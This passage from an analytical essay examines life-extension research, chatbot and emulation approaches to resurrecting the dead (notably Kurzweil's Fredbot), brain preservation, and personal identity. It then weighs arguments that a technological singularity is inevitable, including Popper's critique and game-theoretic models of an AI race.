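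In partial cellular reprogramming, a more ambitious approach, researchers briefly switch on genes that return adult cells to a younger state, and stop before the cells lose their specialised functions. The method has extended the remaining lives of aged animals. Ynet reported in 2026 that most such work was still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary research in people, often aimed at one disease. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and a co-author doubt that doctors could safely treat a whole body this way, because it is difficult to reprogram all adult cells by the right amount. Too little reprogramming leaves a cell old, and too much can make it cancerous.

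Some drugs already help people live longer. FoundMyFitness' *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research* cites the SELECT trial of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, in overweight people with heart disease. Deaths from all causes fell by roughly 19 per cent over about 3.3 years. Since the risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age, that reduction is like being two years younger. Companies would need to introduce an equally good drug every two years to sustain escape velocity this way. Each drug would have to work for nearly everyone and add its full effect to those of all the earlier ones.

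AI has begun to help with drug design. Insilico Medicine used it to find a drug target and design a molecule, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. This is encouraging for one disease, but the trial was far too small and short to measure an effect on lifespan.

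Testing a drug takes longer than designing it. Kurzweil praises Moderna for choosing its Covid vaccine in two days, but the company then spent most of 2020 testing it on people. He expects simulations to produce some of the key safety and effectiveness data within hours by the end of the 2020s. But in about 2006 he also presented torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol, as a sign of the new medicine. Pfizer stopped its large trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. A simulation built on what researchers then believed about cholesterol would probably have missed the danger.

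### Biologists against de Grey

De Grey's repair programme attracted strong criticism from the start. The surgeon and medical historian Sherwin Nuland described him in a 2005 profile for MIT Technology Review as a brilliant visionary whose plan would not work. Later that year, 28 researchers on ageing objected in the journal *EMBO Reports* that none of his proposed therapies had extended the life of any organism. They did not consider it serious science to combine so many untested treatments and promise results within decades.

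De Grey answered that his critics studied how ageing happens, but that repair depended on fields they knew less well, such as stem-cell research. He also argued that the therapies had to work together, so testing one alone would reveal little about the whole programme. The magazine offered a prize to any biologist who could show that the plan was so wrong that it did not deserve debate. In 2006 its judges decided that no entry had done so, but they did not endorse the plan either.

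The critics' original objection is partly out of date, because removing senescent cells, one of de Grey's seven repairs, has since extended the lives of mice. But one successful repair does not show that all seven would work together, and de Grey still lacks the mouse result he said would convince the world.

### How would anyone know?

A small group could reach escape velocity without anyone being able to prove it at first. In a trial with 10,000 treated and 10,000 untreated people aged 60, whose normal risk of death is 1 per cent a year, a treatment that cut the risk by a tenth would lead to about 90 deaths in the treated group in the first year, compared with about 100 in the untreated group. Chance alone typically changes such a difference by about 14, so the first-year result could not show whether the treatment worked. After ten years of continued progress, the treated group's yearly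 risk would still be about 1 per cent, while the untreated group's would have risen to about 2.6 per cent. Fight Aging! similarly expects it to take at least ten to twenty years to learn how a new combination of treatments affects human lifespan.

If most people had access to the treatments, death rates among older people would fall by about 10 per cent every year, so national statistics would show the change sooner. But Kurzweil's forecast covers only "the most diligent and informed people", whom no statistical office counts. Unless someone defines that group and records its deaths, we may still not know after 2032 whether he was right.

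## Could technology bring back the dead?

Even if medicine reached escape velocity tomorrow, it would be too late for people who have already died, including Kurzweil's father, Fredric. Kurzweil hopes to bring him back, and has built a chatbot that answers questions with lines from his father's papers. Companies now sell chatbots that imitate the dead more fluently. But nobody has revived a person from cold storage or run a copy of a human brain on a computer, and letters and recordings omit most of a person's memories.

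Writers on the subject often run together four proposals that start from different materials.

| Proposal | Starting material | Intended result | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Letters, recordings, messages | Software that talks like the person | Already on sale |
| Revival | A body or brain in cold storage | The same body or brain, alive again | Nobody has revived a person |
| Emulation | A detailed scan of the brain | A computer model that works as the brain did | Partial models of worms and flies |
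| Reconstruction | Scattered traces, or none at all | A new mind and perhaps a new body | Speculation |

Digital resurrection means recreating a dead person as software or a robot, by imitation or reconstruction, from the records and remains they left. Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

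### Fredric Kurzweil's fifty boxes

Fredric Kurzweil was a conductor, pianist and music teacher in Vienna. An American philanthropist, Gertrude Sumner Ely, heard him perform in 1937 and offered to help if he ever needed it. The Nazis annexed Austria the next year, and Ely sponsored his American visa, according to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023). Fredric died of a heart attack in 1970, when his son was 22.

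Kurzweil kept fifty boxes of his father Fredric's belongings, including letters, music, bills and a doctoral thesis. He told Kushner (2009), in the *Rolling Stone* profile *When Humans & Machines Merge*, how he wanted to use them to recreate his father. After the singularity, an AI would send microscopic robots to the grave to extract DNA from bone or teeth. Other robots would enter the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who remembered Fredric, and reconstruct their memories of him. The AI would combine all this with the contents of the boxes. The new Fredric could be anything from a character in virtual reality to a working robot.

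In 2016 Kurzweil began a more modest project, a text chatbot based on his father, Fredric, that the family calls Fredbot. The family digitised thousands of Fredric's documents, including lecture notes, love letters and job applications, and Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist who never met her grandfather, helped to transcribe them. When someone types a question, the program searches the archive and replies with relevant lines that Fredric wrote. The family found no recordings of his voice. Recordings of his music survive, but the chatbot doesn't use them, although Amy told NPR that he was shy and expressed himself most fully when he performed.

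Kurzweil said the answers resembled what he remembered his father saying. Because the program quotes his father, the resemblance is weak evidence that it has captured how his father thought. Fredbot can't invent statements by Fredric, but it also can't answer a question that he never wrote about. Amy called it "a reflection of him" and said in 2023 that the technology was already outdated.

Newer language models can write new sentences in a dead person's style, which makes conversation smoother but fabrication more likely. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that by the end of this decade, programs will use messages, photographs and videos to simulate particular people realistically, including their memories and personality traits. He calls such a simulation "You 2". He does not expect back-ups taken from the brain itself until the 2040s. An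 imitation that convinces friends in conversation is plausible by the end of this decade, but it can include only the memories that the person's records contain.

Researchers have only begun to study how such chatbots affect mourners. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten bereaved people who had used chatbots, some as stand-ins for the person they had lost and others as listeners or friends. The interviews can show why people turn to a chatbot but not whether it eases grief, because the study didn't compare them with similar mourners who did without one.

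### From the common task to the Omega Point

The Russian librarian and philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, considered resurrection a moral duty. In *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, which his followers published after his death, he urged humanity to stop fighting wars and work together to raise all its ancestors. People would use science to gather the scattered particles of the dead, and would settle other planets to make room for them. But finding the particles would not be enough, because carbon atoms are interchangeable and a decayed brain has lost the arrangement of its atoms.

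In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined superintelligent machines that would work backwards from surviving traces to simulate the past in detail, and suggested that they might resurrect everyone who had ever lived. This requires the traces to survive in usable form. The heat and sound from a conversation in 1930 have spread out and mixed with everything else, and Moravec did not show how a machine could collect enough of them.

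The American physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way to resurrect the dead without relying on traces they left behind. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe would eventually collapse to a final state, the Omega Point, and that the collapse would supply enough energy for unlimited computation. Future machines could then simulate every possible human being, including everyone who had died. Four years later, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, which counts against a collapse. Tipler answered that intelligent life could bring one about. Even if he is right, simulating all possible people would produce countless near-copies of Fredric Kurzweil with different memories, and nothing in the simulations would identify the real one.

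Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur, bases her proposal on records that people can make today. She calls a person's recorded memories, beliefs and mannerisms a "mindfile", and the software that would bring it to life "mindware". The result would be a "mindclone", which she thinks could be conscious and share the original person's identity. Her foundation has collected mindfiles from volunteers and commissioned Bina48, a talking robotic head based on her wife.

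Cryonics preserves the body or brain itself. The American physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised the idea in the 1960s, arguing that doctors should store the newly dead at very low temperatures until medicine could repair them. Supporters froze the first man, James Bedford, in 1967. Practitioners now replace much of the water in the body with chemicals that harden like glass instead of forming ice crystals. Kurzweil told Kushner that cryonics was his fallback if he died too soon.

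In 2018 Alexey Turchin and Maxim Chernyakov surveyed the methods of resurrection they thought compatible with known science. Besides cryonics and reconstruction from saved data, they considered simulations of all possible people, and machines that would use undiscovered physics to get information from the past. They acknowledged that none of these works today. Turchin treats data collection as a back-up plan in case life extension and cryonics fail.

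### Letters against synapses

The proposals that rely on records raise a question of quantity. Most neuroscientists think that memory depends mainly on synapses, the contacts through which brain cells pass signals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers found 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 per neuron. If the 86 billion neurons of a human brain have as many each, the total is about 3.7 × 10^14 synapses. (This may be several times too high, because most human neurons are small cells with fewer contacts.)

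To describe a synapse, a file has to say which neuron it leads to, which takes about 36 bits, since 2^36 is close to 86 billion. Another 5 bits can distinguish 32 levels of strength. The total is

3.7 × 10^14 × 41 bits ≈ 1.5 × 10^16 bits ≈ 1.9 petabytes

Another method gives a similar result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

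The table compares this with what a person might leave behind, assuming that a box holds 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters each, and that a person lives for 80 years, is awake for 16 hours a day and speaks 16,000 words a day.

| Record | Approximate size | Size of the brain file compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty boxes of paper, as plain text | 250 megabytes | 8 million times as large |
| Every word spoken in a lifetime, as text | 2.8 gigabytes | 700,000 times |
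| Sound recording of every waking hour | 3.4 terabytes | 560 times |
| Compressed video of every waking hour | 210 terabytes | 9 times |

These ratios exaggerate the problem in one way, because much of the brain's wiring is common to all healthy people and nobody would need to recover it from letters. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from experiments on learning and forgetting that an adult remembers only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Fredric's boxes would hold twice that much.

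But they would mostly hold different information. A box of bills takes up as much space as a box of love letters, and neither records what Fredric remembered about his first concert. Even continuous video would mostly show rooms and other people, and would miss every thought he kept to himself. An archive's size limits how much it can reveal about a person, but even a large archive may reveal very little.

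### What guesswork could fill in

A statistical model can fill some of the gaps with what it has learned from other people. It could infer, without any of Fredric's letters, that he spoke German, could read a score and knew the main streets of Vienna. With enough of his writing, it could also predict his vocabulary and many of his opinions. His DNA would help with his appearance and perhaps some of his temperament, but it would not contain his memories, which differ even between identical twins with almost the same DNA.

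Guesswork does much worse on private details. Suppose a model could guess any unrecorded yes-or-no fact about Fredric with 90 per cent accuracy. Out of 100 unrelated facts, it would get about 90 right, which might impress his family. Its chance of getting all 100 right would be about one in 38,000, and nobody could tell which ten or so were wrong. Most memories also have far more than two plausible versions. For someone who left no records at all, a model could produce a believable person of the right time and place, but there would be no basis for choosing that person over millions of others.

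Relatives could add some facts from memory, but only what they had observed or been told. Kurzweil was born after his father, Fredric, left Vienna, so he can't remember Fredric's youth there. A reconstruction based on Kurzweil's memories would also tend to match his idea of his father, so it would prove little if he recognized the result.

Kurzweil could run a fairer test by giving a model forty-five of the boxes and having it predict what Fredric wrote in the other five. Success would show that the model had learned more than a set of quotations. It would still reveal nothing about the memories Fredric never wrote down, which are the ones a reconstruction most needs to recover.

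### Could a preserved brain keep its memories?

Preserving the brain avoids much of this guesswork if its structure still holds the memories. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 article in favour of the practice, gives several reasons to think that long-term memory can survive a pause in brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Some avalanche victims have also recovered after long periods without blood flow to the brain.

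Worms that had learned a behaviour before scientists froze them still showed it after thawing. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the worm researchers, notes that no independent team has repeated the experiment. A worm has about 300 neurons and is much easier to cool and warm evenly than a human brain.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They agreed much less about what a scanner would have to measure. Asked whether someone could in principle read a specific memory from a complete, static snapshot of a brain, 46 per cent said yes and 32 per cent said no.

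The survey then described a brain that scientists had fixed with chemicals and stored in the cold, under ideal conditions.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Could anyone decode at least some long-term memories from it? | 41% |
| Could it yield an emulation with the original's memories, using activity recordings only from other members of the species? | 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same brain's cells? | 62% |

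The answers behind the 41 per cent figure clustered around 75 per cent and 10 per cent, so relatively few people held the middle view. Expertise in memory made no clear difference. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists the researchers reached took part, so the sample may not represent the field. One author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly enthusiasts.

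A cryonics customer's odds of living again are lower than these figures, because the questions assumed perfect preservation, while real brains start to deteriorate when blood stops flowing. The brain also has to stay in storage. If the organisation that keeps it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Multiplying that by the survey's 40 per cent leaves about 15 per cent, before accounting for damage or the chance that nobody builds the technology. The survey gives no reason to expect that Fredric, whose brain nobody preserved, could be brought back.

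The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of a human brain emulation by about 2125 and a 10 per cent chance by 2075, decades after Kurzweil's date for brain back-ups. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a more optimistic forecast, with the first emulation arriving within the next few decades. Its author thought the idea was absurd in 2023 but changed his mind after a year of research.

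### What the digital flies can do

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards a smell and ate. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a person, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon's brain model came from work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They started with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers slice a brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace each cell through the stack. People then correct the tracing errors. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian account of the project in Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the researchers measured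 from what they assumed. They took the wiring and the number of contacts from the map, used a separate program to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and gave every neuron the same electrical threshold and timing.

The simple model still made useful predictions. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They tested its predictions on living flies, and some were right and others wrong.

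A larger map followed in September 2026, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games, but Mineault (2026) concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. He explains that the model in one popular demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of its visual input, and that in other projects, extra software trained on top of the map produced most of the behavior.

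Even a complete fly model would not settle the main question about resurrection, which is whether an emulation could reproduce a particular person. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike from one fly to the next, while learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. Shiu's model reproduced an instinct that flies share, but bringing back a person would require reproducing the ways that person's experiences had changed their brain.

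| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Median date for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, since 1986 | About 2045 |
| Fruit fly | More than 166,000 | All | Not asked |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | About 2065 |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | About 2125 |

Neuroscientists have had a map of the worm's neural connections for forty years, but the median respondent expected an emulation to take about twenty more. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers can't learn from a wiring map alone how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell behaves. They also need recordings from living brains, and no method yet captures more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

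Mapping is getting much cheaper, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain's wiring would take up to 17 years, with proofreading alone costing 7 to 21 billion dollars. Asimov Press now estimates about five years and 100 million dollars for the same map, thanks to better microscopy and AI proofreading. At the same cost per neuron, a human map would cost roughly 120 billion dollars. A large government programme could afford that, but it would cover only the wiring of one brain, without any recordings from living brains.

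### Would a perfect copy be the same person?

Kurzweil regards people as patterns of information, so he thinks that if scientists overcame all these obstacles and produced an exact copy of someone's brain, the copy would be that person. "A person is a mind file," he told Kushner. In his 2005 book he compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water keeps changing. Sarosiek (2025) reports in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that Kurzweil's 2024 book compares minds to image files, which look the same on a floppy disk or a USB drive.

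The pattern view explains why people survive the constant replacement of atoms in their bodies. Kurzweil extends this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain with electronic parts, one small piece at a time. The patient doesn't seem to die at any step, yet ends up with the same electronic brain that a copying machine could have built all at once. But gradual replacement starts with a living brain, so it can't bring back the dead, even if it preserves identity.

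The file comparison also invites an objection, because anyone can copy a file twice. In the 1950s the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named Charles who wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, the seventeenth-century conspirator. If this can happen to Charles, it can also happen to his brother Robert. The brothers are two different men, so they can't both be Fawkes. Neither has a better claim than the other, so Williams concluded that neither is Fawkes.

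A defender of the pattern view could add that a copy is the original only if no other copy exists. But then whether a robot in Boston is Fredric Kurzweil could depend on whether someone has secretly built a second one in Vienna. It seems strange for a person's survival to depend on events in another city that don't affect him.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, accepted that the duplicates can't both be identical to the original, but denied that this matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that people have reason to care about the continuation of their memories, intentions and character, which he called Relation R, rather than identity itself. The replica has this relation to the traveller. If the machine made two replicas, both would have it, so the outcome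 would not be as bad as death, even though neither replica would be the traveller.

Parfit's answer supports survival through brain emulation more strongly than it supports the reconstruction of Fredric. A faithful scan would carry memories from the original brain to the copy, so the copy would remember a concert because the original had been there. In a reconstruction from fifty boxes of records, only the memories that left some trace in those records would have that connection. A model would fill in the rest with guesses about people like Fredric, and even an accurate guess would not preserve the original memory. Philosophers who think that a person is a living animal would deny that the person survives in either case, since neither continues the animal's life.

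Another objection is that a copy might have no experiences. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, told Kushner that he had no idea whether an uploaded mind would be conscious in the way people are. The research roadmap *Biostasis* describes a dispute among specialists. Some think reproducing the brain's computations would be enough for consciousness, while others think the hardware would need the same physical interactions as a brain.

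Kurzweil's answer draws on panprotopsychism, the idea that all matter has some basic property from which consciousness can arise. According to Sarosiek, he holds that consciousness awakens wherever information becomes complex enough, in silicon as well as in living cells. She objects that he treats a speculative idea about the mystery of consciousness as a solution to it. She also argues that experience depends on having a vulnerable body, and that an upload would compute without feeling. Her criticism is persuasive, but her own claim about bodies is no easier to prove. An exact emulation would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would talk as the original did.

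Kurzweil conceded to Kushner that the new Fredric might not be the father he mourns. He still thought the project worthwhile because, he argued, a life that was valuable in the past should be valuable in the future. That is a reason to create someone very like Fredric, even if Fredric himself would still be dead.

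## Do the arguments that a singularity is inevitable succeed?

Kurzweil's plans for himself and his father depend on a singularity that he treats as certain. Horner points out in *Googling the Future* that Kurzweil's 2005 book says what "will" happen, without even a cautionary "may". The four main arguments for this confidence are that progress follows a law, that people eventually build whatever is possible, that competition forces someone to build it, and that many independent inventors would get there anyway. None shows that a singularity would happen regardless of what people choose. The argument from competition comes closest, but its strength depends on what rivals can find out about each other and how much they fear the result.

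### Is there a law of progress?

The argument from a law runs:

1. Technology has advanced faster and faster throughout history.
2. A law causes this acceleration, so it will continue.
3. If it continues, it will bring a singularity.
4. Therefore, there will be a singularity.

Kurzweil applies his law to far more than computers. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces growing order back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, expects intelligence to eventually "saturate" the universe, and has called the singularity our "destiny".

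Karl Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher of science, called such theories historicism, the belief that history develops by fixed rules towards a definite end. His most prominent target was the Marxist version, but according to the blog Farnam Street, he also criticised the theory that humanity inevitably progresses towards a happier state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his complaint about people who mistake "trends such as technical progress" for laws.

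In Popper's sense, a law is universal and conditional. For example, pure water boils if it is heated to 100 °C at sea level. A trend is a fact about one place and period, such as the fall in the price of computing since 1939. It lasts only as long as the conditions that cause it, so a forecaster who relies on it needs to know what they are. Kurzweil does name a cause, which is feedback from better tools. But in his own equations the growth rate rises only if spending on computing keeps rising, so his law holds only if people keep spending more, whatever they come to think of the results.

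Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance only by combining conditional laws of motion with the present positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth, so even these predictions are not unconditional prophecies. Over long periods, this method works only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Unlike the solar system, human society has none of these properties.

Popper thought his early arguments made historicism a poor method without refuting it. As the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, he announced in 1957 that he had since found a refutation:

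1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Anyone who predicts the full content of a discovery has already made it. For example, someone who could have explained in 1999 exactly how the chatbots of 2025 would work would have invented them.

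A writer for Mises Wire agrees that people will probably keep learning things nobody expected, but denies that Popper proved this by logic. The writer adds that Popper could be right about knowledge and Marxists could still be right that capitalism would end. This second objection matters more here, because unforeseen discoveries will change many things about the future but might leave one particular outcome untouched. Popper's argument therefore defeats the claim to have a science of history, but it doesn't show that a singularity won't happen.

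### Steady totals from unpredictable inventions

Kurzweil's best reply to Popper is that a total can be predictable even when its parts are not. Suppose that 10,000 research projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success in a given year. Nobody can say which will succeed, but the number of successes will typically be within about 30 of 1,000. Computing has behaved a little like this. Someone in 1930 could have extended the curve of computing power per dollar and made a roughly correct forecast without foreseeing the transistor.

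But the total stays steady only while each project's chance of success stays at 10 per cent. If a shortage of money cuts every project's chance to 5 per cent, about 500 projects succeed, a fall nearly 17 times as large as the usual variation. No one could have predicted that fall from the earlier totals. Similarly, world population followed a hyperbola only until birth rates fell.

So the reply justifies assigning a high probability to the trend continuing, as long as its causes look secure, but it can't justify certainty. The same limit applies to critics who replace the exponential with an S-curve. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

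Horner concludes that technological forecasting is "essentially fraudulent". That goes too far, because a forecaster who states a probability and reports failed predictions does not claim to know a law. Perone makes a better distinction in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), where he criticises only the practice of presenting predictions of a singularity as science, not the predictions themselves.

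### Will people eventually build whatever is possible?

The argument from time needs no trend at all:

1. A singularity is possible.
2. Given enough time, people do everything that is possible.
3. Therefore, there will eventually be a singularity.

Vinge described a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that the singularity might never come if the minority was right.

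The probabilistic argument that everything possible eventually happens assumes that an event has the same chance of happening every year, which may not be true. If that chance is always p, the chance that the event has happened within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^t, which approaches certainty as t grows, however small p is.

| Chance of the event each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
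|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Always 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% at first, then 5% smaller each year | 8% | 18% | 18% |

In the last row, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent, even over a million years. The chance of a singularity could shrink like this if a war destroyed the industry that makes chips, if people lost interest, or if a ban grew stronger as institutions formed around it. Chalmers excluded such events with his condition "absent defeaters", but anyone who claims a singularity is certain has to show that these events can't happen.

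The premise that people will eventually do whatever is physically possible is also self-defeating. A lasting worldwide agreement never to build superhuman machines is physically possible, so the premise implies that people will eventually reach such an agreement. If they reach it before they build such machines, there will be no singularity.

Even a sound version of this argument would give no date, since it would be as compatible with the year 5000 as with 2045. It also leaves no way to tell whether a ban has prevented a technology or only delayed it. However long the ban has lasted, a believer can say that the technology is still coming, so even fifty years without it would not test the forecast.

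### Does competition force someone to build it?

Vinge thought that rivalry made a singularity certain, provided it was possible. His argument runs:

1. Superhuman machines would give their owners a great advantage, "economic, military, even artistic".
2. Each rival therefore does best by building them, whatever the others do.
3. Rivals do what is best for them.
4. Therefore, someone will build them.

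He concluded that a country that banned such machines would merely let another country get them first. He also expected safety rules to fail, because a machine with strict built-in rules would be less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain why a lead in AI could bring such a large advantage. A country that lags slightly in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But an intelligence explosion might produce many generations of technology in a short time, so that a lead of a few months would let one country safely disarm its nuclear rivals. This makes the argument that countries will race partly circular, because fear of losing the race is strongest among people who already expect the explosion. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, a short lead brings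 a modest advantage, and countries have less reason to race.

An example can test the claim that each rival does best by building. Two countries can each race to build superhuman AI or wait. If both wait, they develop AI slowly and share benefits worth 4 to each. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10, so two equal racers each gain 0 on average. Racing may also cause an accident that harms both countries equally. The chance is 10 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do. The table gives one country's expected result.

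| What the two countries do | No cost from accidents | An accident costs 100 | An accident costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, the rival waits | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| It waits, the rival races | −10 | −20 | −40 |
| Both race | 0 | −15 | −45 |

If accidents do no harm, Vinge is right. A country gets 10 by racing and 4 by waiting if its rival waits, and 0 by racing and −10 by waiting if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

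If an accident would mean a loss of 100 for each country, each does best to copy its rival. If the rival waits, waiting brings 4 and racing brings 0, while if the rival races, racing brings −15 and waiting brings −20. Both countries can therefore keep waiting or both can keep racing, depending on what each expects of the other. A government that believes a race is inevitable will join it, and its rival will then do best to join as well. Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion without a model, writing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

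If an accident would cost 300, waiting is better whatever the rival does. More generally, if C is the cost of an accident, racing against a rival that waits pays only when

10 − 0.10·C > 4, or C < 60

and racing against a rival that races pays only when

−0.15·C > −10 − 0.10·C, or C < 200

Below 60 both countries race, and above 200 both wait. Between 60 and 200, what they do depends on whether they trust each other. The numbers are invented, but the existence of these three situations doesn't depend on the particular values.

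However, fear of accidents prevents a race only if both sides share it. Shulman and Armstrong expect the countries that are most optimistic or careless about the danger to take the lead. If one government ignores accidents and the other puts their harm at 100, the careless one races, and the worried one then does best to race too.

Verification can change the result even for countries with no fear of accidents. Suppose both sign a treaty to wait, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat before it wins. A country that gets caught loses 5 through sanctions. If the other side keeps its word, cheating brings

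10·(1 − d) − 5·d = 10 − 15·d

When d exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 4 from waiting, so the inspectors only have to catch more than two cheats in five, provided they do it in time.

Shulman and Armstrong doubt that countries could enforce an agreement to restrict AI development. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. A country that breaks a nuclear agreement can be punished afterwards, but one that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore any punishment. Since they wrote, training leading models has come to require huge data centres, which are much harder to hide than a research team. Better algorithms could make cheating easier to hide again by allowing training at smaller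 sites.

Vinge's argument is also stronger when there are more rivals. If two capable rivals each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of each other, the chance that both keep to it is 81 per cent. With ten rivals, the chance that all keep to it falls to 35 per cent, and a single cheat may be enough to defeat the agreement. But Shulman and Armstrong note that countries have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, since AI accidents threaten everyone. They also suggest that an early AI system might help to enforce an agreement.

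Competition therefore makes a race likely under some conditions, and governments can change several of them. Vinge himself compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people still had the freedom to set its starting conditions.

### Would other inventors get there anyway?

Mechanize, an American company that aims to automate all work, made the case for many inventors in an essay by its founders. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. In outline, they argue:

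1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, several people soon make the next invention independently.
3. If an invention offers quick and overwhelming advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can replace human workers offers such advantages.
5. Therefore, someone will build it.

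The essay supports this with examples of near-simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available in about 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of parallel discoveries into a collection of 1,546 cases.

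These examples are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would still have had telephones. But the lists contain only inventions that somebody made. Nobody has a list of the machines that people could have built but didn't, so even 1,546 cases can't show what share of possible inventions get made.

The inventors also shared the conditions that made their work worthwhile. Suppose that 20 teams each have an independent, even chance of making an invention within ten years. The chance that all of them fail is about one in a million, and if a government closes half the teams, it rises only to about one in a thousand. But if all 20 need the same scarce chips and can't get them, none succeeds. Parallel discovery shows that stopping one inventor is useless, but it doesn't show that a policy that changes prices, supplies or laws for everyone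 would fail too.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that societies with no contact developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, taxes and a hereditary nobility. But the similarity is only very general. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but people there did not use carts. The timing differed even more. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than two thousand years earlier than in Mesoamerica. If convergence allows delays of that size, it is little help in predicting whether a singularity will happen in this century or in the next twenty centuries.

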